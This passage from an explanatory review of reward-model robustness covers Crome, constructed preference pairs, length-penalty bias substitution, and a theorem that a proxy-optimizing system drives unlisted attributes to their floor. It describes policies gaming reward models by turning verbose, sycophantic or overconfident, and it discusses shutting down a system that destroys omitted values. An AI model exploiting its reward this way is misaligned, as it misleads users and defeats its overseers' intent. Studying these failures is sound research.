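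*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports that Crome ranked responses more accurately than RRM and the plain reward model under 21 of 23 alterations. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the pairs, Crome was more accurate under 18. The original benchmark was not public, so the developers rebuilt it from its description. The table gives accuracy for the pairwise Gemma-2-9B models.

| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
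|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome was slightly the worst of the three on new pairs from its own training source and clearly the best on altered text. Part of its lead on reWordBench is simply its lead on RewardBench, since a model that ranks more of the original pairs correctly has more to lose. As a share of their RewardBench accuracy, the plain model lost 26% on the altered text, RRM 22% and Crome 17%. (The paper's own text puts Crome's loss at 19.8%, which would leave it only narrowly ahead of RRM.)

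Most of reWordBench measures whether a reward model ignores irrelevant changes, not whether it has learned to value something new. A model trained on accuracy and clarity may learn to ignore typing errors without learning to value candour. The developers also say it is still an open question whether Crome would resist spurious attributes very unlike anything in its training data.

A reward model can learn a preference about an attribute even when that attribute is held constant within pairs. About two-thirds of Li and colleagues' edited captions have exactly the same length as the originals, yet their reward models acquired strong and inconsistent preferences about length. With the same training recipe, the smallest version scored 99.8% on a length-sensitive benchmark category and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%. The smallest version's rewards fell with length, while the 8-billion-parameter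 version's rose. These preferences arise partly because training also compares each chosen caption with the rejected captions of other images in the same batch, where length varies freely and nothing in the design pushes its weight to zero.

### Selection and training with the learned scores

Best-of-N sampling tests whether a reward model can choose among a policy's own responses. Crome picked better responses than its rivals, but training on Li and colleagues' edited captions did not help. They had Qwen3-VL write 16 captions for each image and measured how often the selected caption mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Averaged over four combinations of task and caption writer, the rate was 39.7% with the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on edited captions, 39.1% with a random pick, and 37.1% with a single caption generated by always taking the most likely next word. A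 perfect selector would have reached 7.7%.

The reward models had retained the preference they were trained on. When Li and colleagues took a caption, introduced one error into a copy, and put the copy among the 16, every model ranked the original above the copy at least 93% of the time. The models could detect that an edit had made a caption worse, but could not identify the most truthful of 16 independently written captions. Such captions differ in many features unrelated to truth, and these can easily outweigh a difference in truthfulness that was decisive when everything else was equal.

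Training on the policy's own mistakes worked better. Li and colleagues used automatic checks to pair correct and incorrect responses from the policy to the same prompt, then trained a reward model on 3,462 of these pairs. The reward model cut the share of captions with invented objects to 32.1%, and it also helped on a captioning task left out of its training. However, it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 67.9% for the model trained on edited captions. The same check labelled the captions and measured the result, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of error. But unlike the edited captions, these pairs matched the choice the reward model would later have to make.

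Training a policy is a harder test, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model before and after BiasReducer's edits. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies to 100 new prompts. It rated 53% of Qwen3-4B's replies needlessly long before training, 74% after training with the original reward model and 58% after training with the edited one. For Llama-3.2-3B the figures, in the same order, were 66%, 70% and 55%. Policies trained with the edited model were also less sycophantic than those trained with the original, though by only a few replies in each hundred, and quality was the same or slightly better. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with the reward models fine-tuned on constructed pairs, so the experiment supports editing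 the last layer but does not test the pairs.

When one bias is removed, a policy can respond by exploiting another, as Baldo and colleagues' experiment suggested. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens of response. With the penalty, responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and they were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. In the run without a penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

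A plausible reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words. A 30-token statement of uncertainty lowers the score by 1.2 points at the milder penalty and 2.4 at the stronger one, far more than the candour weight of 0.50 in the medical example. This experiment used a length penalty, not constructed pairs, but in a linear model, pairs that lower the weight on length change the scores in the same way. A developer who builds pairs against padding could therefore reduce candour without noticing.

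Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on a fixed set of responses, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in it. The outcomes differ only in the responses the optimized policy goes on to write. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend applying the corrected reward model to at least two policies, by best-of-N or by training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. BiasReducer's evaluation comes fairly close to this. Its judge was also asked to flag unsupported confidence, which rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, but the published results cover only quality, verbosity, sycophancy and length.

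## Whether constructed pairs only lengthen the designer's list

Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy after training, so that developers can check whether a correction has shifted the policy towards one of those faults. They acknowledge that this can't rule out a shift towards a fault that nobody measured. Constructed pairs have the same limit, because they cover only the attributes that somebody thought of, and training may degrade the rest.

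### What an incomplete list can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this objection into a theorem. They describe the world by a set of attributes, and people value having more of each. Each attribute uses up limited resources, so only some combinations are feasible, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. A designer gives an AI system a proxy, a score that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The system then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

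If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute and raise the proxy further.

The loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, for any level of total value, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough that its loss outweighs every gain elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the boundedness condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee, and that it typically holds because of diminishing returns.

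Suppose a policy divides 10 units of effort among five attributes that matter equally. Effort could stand for the words in a response, since words used for facts can't also be used for caveats. The policy splits its effort evenly among the listed attributes and gives the others as little as it can. The table shows the total value over all five attributes for four ways of turning effort into value.

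| Attributes listed | Sum of effort | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms | Sum of logarithms, at least 0.01 units each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 | 5.48 | no lower limit | −5.60 |
| Four | 10 | 6.32 | no lower limit | −0.94 |
| All five | 10 | 7.07 | 3.47 | 3.47 |

With a plain sum, the attributes are perfect substitutes and omitting some does no harm. With square roots, an attribute that gets no effort contributes zero, so the loss is limited and each addition to the list helps. With logarithms, an attribute's value falls without limit as its effort approaches zero. Listing a fourth attribute then does not help, because the fifth can still lower the total without limit. The last column restores a floor, so a longer list helps again.

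The objection is therefore strongest where the designer has forgotten an indispensable attribute and nothing protects it. It also assumes that optimization continues to its limit, but a policy trained with a drift penalty stops earlier. With β = 1, a three-point lead multiplies a response's odds by about 20, and further training does not increase them. Weakening the penalty or raising the scores moves the policy closer to the theorem's case.

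### How adding one attribute can weaken another

The theorem treats an omitted attribute as one that the proxy ignores. Editing other attributes may do more damage than omission alone, by making a model rely less on the omitted attribute. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found this effect in text classifiers.

One of their tasks was to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. If the premise describes two children eating a pizza, it follows that two children are eating something. An annotator can reverse the label by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. Every other word now appears under both labels, so a simple classifier trained on these two examples relies only on the verb. It fails when another edit changes "two" to "three". Joshi and He prove that a linear model can perform worse when trained on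 edited data than on unedited data if the edits cover too few of the features that determine the label.

They tested this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Each training set had 1,400 examples. The ordinary set contained no edits, and in each of the other sets, half the examples were edits of one kind. The table gives the percentage accuracy on six kinds of edit.

| Training set | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
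|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

When the test edits differed in kind from the training edits, classifiers trained on the edited data did worse than those trained on ordinary data in 11 of 15 cases. On a second task, answering yes-or-no questions, classifiers trained on the edited data did better in 10 of 12 such cases. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples in that data were edits, so the ordinary examples may have kept the classifier from ignoring features the edits didn't change. Joshi and He also found that using more kinds of edit, with the same total number of examples, improved accuracy on a different dataset. *CORE* (2022) followed up with a method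 for generating more varied edits.

The effect is different in a reward model. A classifier is trained on the unedited words under opposite labels, so it learns that they are irrelevant. In a preference pair those words cancel out, so the reward model learns nothing about them from that pair. But the harm can still come from the ordinary pairs that developers mix in.

Suppose accuracy and candour always go together in the ordinary pairs, and judges choose the better answer 90% of the time. These pairs fix the sum of the two weights at ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and training from zero gives each attribute a weight of 1.10. Now add constructed pairs that differ only in accuracy and favour the accurate answer 99% of the time. These fix the accuracy weight at 4.60, so the candour weight must fall to −2.40 to keep the sum at 2.20. The reward model now penalizes candour, although judges chose the candid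 answer in 90% of the ordinary pairs and the constructed pairs did not test candour. If the constructed labels favoured accuracy only 80% of the time, the weights would be 1.39 for accuracy and 0.81 for candour. Overconfident labels on a listed attribute can therefore make the weight on a correlated, unlisted attribute negative.

That is a calculation for a linear model. Joshi and He trained classifiers on edits of one attribute and tested them on edits of another, but no published experiment seems to do the same with reward models. The nearest evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who applied a length penalty during reinforcement learning and found that it made the policy more confident and less accurate. At the strongest penalty, accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the policy's stated confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

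Not every link between attributes causes such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues also studied 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might be expected to encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in their training runs.

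### Updating the list as faults appear

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the designer inspect the results at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the system off. This does not help against the worst possible system, which could destroy an unlisted attribute for a negligible gain in a listed one, so the designer's only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Their guarantee holds only if the system is efficient, meaning that it gives up an unlisted attribute only to free resources for a listed one.

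If the system is efficient, the designer should list the attributes where a small increase would add the most value for the resources it uses. Each update to the list then improves the outcome, provided that the system changes the world slowly relative to how often the designer makes updates. This improvement is guaranteed only up to a point. If the system can also hold every unlisted attribute fixed, and the attributes have diminishing returns, the designer can reach the best possible state by repeatedly listing just two attributes, the one that most needs resources and the one that least needs them.

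In the square-root example, optimizing three attributes left them with 3.33 units each and the other two with none, for a value of 5.48. The designer now lists one well-supplied attribute and one neglected one, and holds the rest fixed. The system splits 3.33 units evenly between the two, and the value rises to 6.23. Repeating this with another well-supplied attribute and the remaining neglected one raises the value to 6.99, close to the maximum of 7.07. After the first round, the designer never has to list more than two attributes at once.

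On this view, the remedy is to lengthen or change the list, and constructed pairs make each update easy. Sun and colleagues did this when they saw their policy producing self-praise and wrote a rule against it. Bukharin and colleagues also did this when they attacked and retrained a reward model in rounds.

But the designer in the example could see all five attributes and knew which were getting too little effort. A designer who has forgotten about candour won't notice that it has disappeared. Holding the other attributes fixed is also hard, because constructed pairs keep them constant in the training data, but training can still change them in the policy's behaviour. The drift penalty comes closer to keeping the behaviour constant, but it discourages wanted and unwanted changes alike.

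### Listing only the attributes that matter

Crome shortens the designer's task because it edits only causal attributes and needs no list of spurious ones. This helps because a response can have any number of irrelevant features. But *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* assumes, including in its theorem, that the reward depends only on the causal attributes. If the language model that names the attributes leaves out one that matters, no edit will target it.

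The prompt requires this model to list exactly five mutually exclusive attributes per question, with importance scores that add up to 1. For the question about global warming, accuracy received 0.3 and conciseness 0.1. Five is arbitrary, but the list changes with the question, so the lists for some 60,000 questions can together cover far more than five attributes.

Editing a broad attribute also changes narrower ones that nobody named. For example, the original answer about global warming ended by describing the issue as complex, with multiple causes, while the rewrite meant to reduce accuracy describes it as simple, with one major cause. A reward model trained on this pair learns something about overstatement, which was not one of the five attributes. The drawback is that the edit is less isolated than its label suggests.

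### Ties and qualities that matter under any question

Crome's tie labels raise a further problem for attributes missing from the list. They train the reward model to score two responses equally when neither answers the question. That is reasonable for completeness, but some qualities matter whatever the question. An abusive answer to a question about computer cables is worse than a polite one, even if both are off the subject. The ties could therefore teach the model to ignore harm. This is an inference from the training loss, not a finding of the paper.

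The linear model can be used to calculate how large the effect could be. Suppose ordinary pairs that differ in harmlessness favour the harmless response 80% of the time, which gives harmlessness a weight of 1.39. If an equal number of such pairs are added as ties and no edits target harmlessness, the effective share falls to 65% and the weight to 0.62. Crome's filter could add to the problem. It keeps a tie only if the old reward model clearly preferred one of the two responses, so if that model had rightly learned to penalise abuse everywhere, the filter would keep the ties that weaken that penalty.

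Yet Crome's safety scores rose. With the pairwise version of Gemma-2-9B, the plain reward model was 77.5% accurate on RewardBench's safety category, and Crome was 87.1% accurate. The edited pairs probably explain the rise. Crome's developers say these pairs show more clearly where harmful content begins, and this gain could outweigh a loss from the ties. RRM, which also uses ties, scored below the plain model in this setting (74.7%) but above it in four of the other five settings.

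The ties may also have done little damage because the reward model learned to penalize harm only in answers that address the question. Such a model would fit the ties and still do well on RewardBench, where most safety prompts are about how to answer a sensitive or harmful request. A better test would give the model two off-topic responses, one of them abusive, and check whether it prefers the one that isn't. If it doesn't, the developers could exclude pairs that differ in a quality that always matters from the ties, but they would need a list of those qualities.

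### Letting a language model write the list

A language model can propose attributes for every prompt, which no designer has time to do, but it may overlook the same attributes a designer would. Zhang and colleagues found that when models wrote their own criteria for RubricBench, the models often missed requirements that the prompt implied but did not state.

*RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in medicine. It compared model-written criteria with human-written ones for questions from HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The models captured some of the general intent but missed the fine-grained criteria that reflect clinical knowledge. Showing a model the human criteria for similar questions helped most. However, the study measured how closely the two sets matched, and a model's criterion can be useful without resembling a human one.

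*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. It attributes the weakness to models describing what a good response looks like, when a useful criterion has to separate two responses of nearly equal quality. Its method extracts such criteria from preference pairs, stores them in a bank and learns which to apply to a given prompt. It then refines the bank with pairs that are hard to separate. On RubricBench, this narrowed the accuracy gap to human criteria from 24.1 points to 0.3.

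This greatly weakens the claim that a person has to write the list. The original difficulty remains, though, because the criteria come from preference pairs, and an attribute that never differs within those pairs can't enter the bank. Matching human accuracy also shows only that the criteria work as well as the annotators' criteria on these pairs, and the annotators may have forgotten something too.

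Using several models might help if their lists omit different attributes. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma inherited different values, so lists written by models from different families may also differ in what they omit. But the families are trained on much of the same text, so some attributes will be missing from all the lists.

Reward models that take principles as input remove most of the delay for a designer who repeatedly updates the list, as Sun and colleagues did with their prohibitions. But a person or a model still has to state the attribute.

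### Searching for what the list leaves out

Automated searches can find attributes that nobody thought to look for. *UNMASK* (2026) applies a method for discovering superficial cues in labelled text to the pairs in RewardBench 2. Without being told what to look for, the method found that length and formatting were strongly associated with the rejected responses in one category. On factual questions, the main cue was headings. In the safety category, apologetic refusals separated chosen from rejected responses most sharply, with an odds ratio of 161.

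The last result shows why a search needs a judge to decide which associations are faults. If the prompts ask for help with something dangerous, a refusal should win, so the association is not a fault. It is a serious fault if a reward model learns from it to favour apologies in general, but the statistics are the same in both cases.

Searches that start from a reward model have the same need. He and colleagues derived their six suspected faults from only 50 pairs of responses, but somebody still has to decide whether rewarding precise uncertainty ranges is a fault. REFORM, the search by Pathmanathan and Huang, relies on a steered language model to write responses that really are good or bad. Christian and colleagues went furthest in avoiding a list of test responses. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to a prompt, then examined the highest and lowest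 scores. But they used word categories from psychology, also a list that somebody wrote, to turn these results into statements about values.

A designer can add a fault such as sycophancy to the list and still have no way to correct it cleanly. Fein and colleagues studied cases in which a reward model identified the right answer on its own but could change its preference when the user suggested an answer. When they edited the model's internal features to remove this tendency to agree, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses, because the features did not separate the two kinds of agreement.

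### What ordinary preferences add

The theorem's proxy gives omitted attributes no weight, but reward models usually give them some. Reward models learn from ordinary comparisons as well as constructed ones, and a person who compares two whole responses reacts to many qualities that no designer listed. The language model that a reward model starts from also affects how it weighs attributes.

Giving the unlisted attributes even a small weight in the right direction greatly changes the result. In the logarithmic version of the effort example, listing three attributes and giving the other two zero weight led to an unlimited loss. Suppose instead that ordinary data gives each of those two a weight of 0.1, a tenth of what it should be. The policy then spends 3.125 units on each listed attribute and 0.3125 on each of the others, for a total value of 1.09. That is well below the best possible 3.47,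 but the loss is finite. An incomplete list therefore need not be ruinous if the rest of the training data gives the unlisted attributes roughly sensible weights.

This protection works only if the attributes differ within the ordinary pairs and the judges prefer the better side. Candour did differ within pairs in HH-RLHF, but annotators apparently didn't prefer the more candid side, since they tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected. If a reward model learns a negative weight for candour from such data, the policy gets more reward by removing candour altogether, which is worse than if the reward model ignored it.
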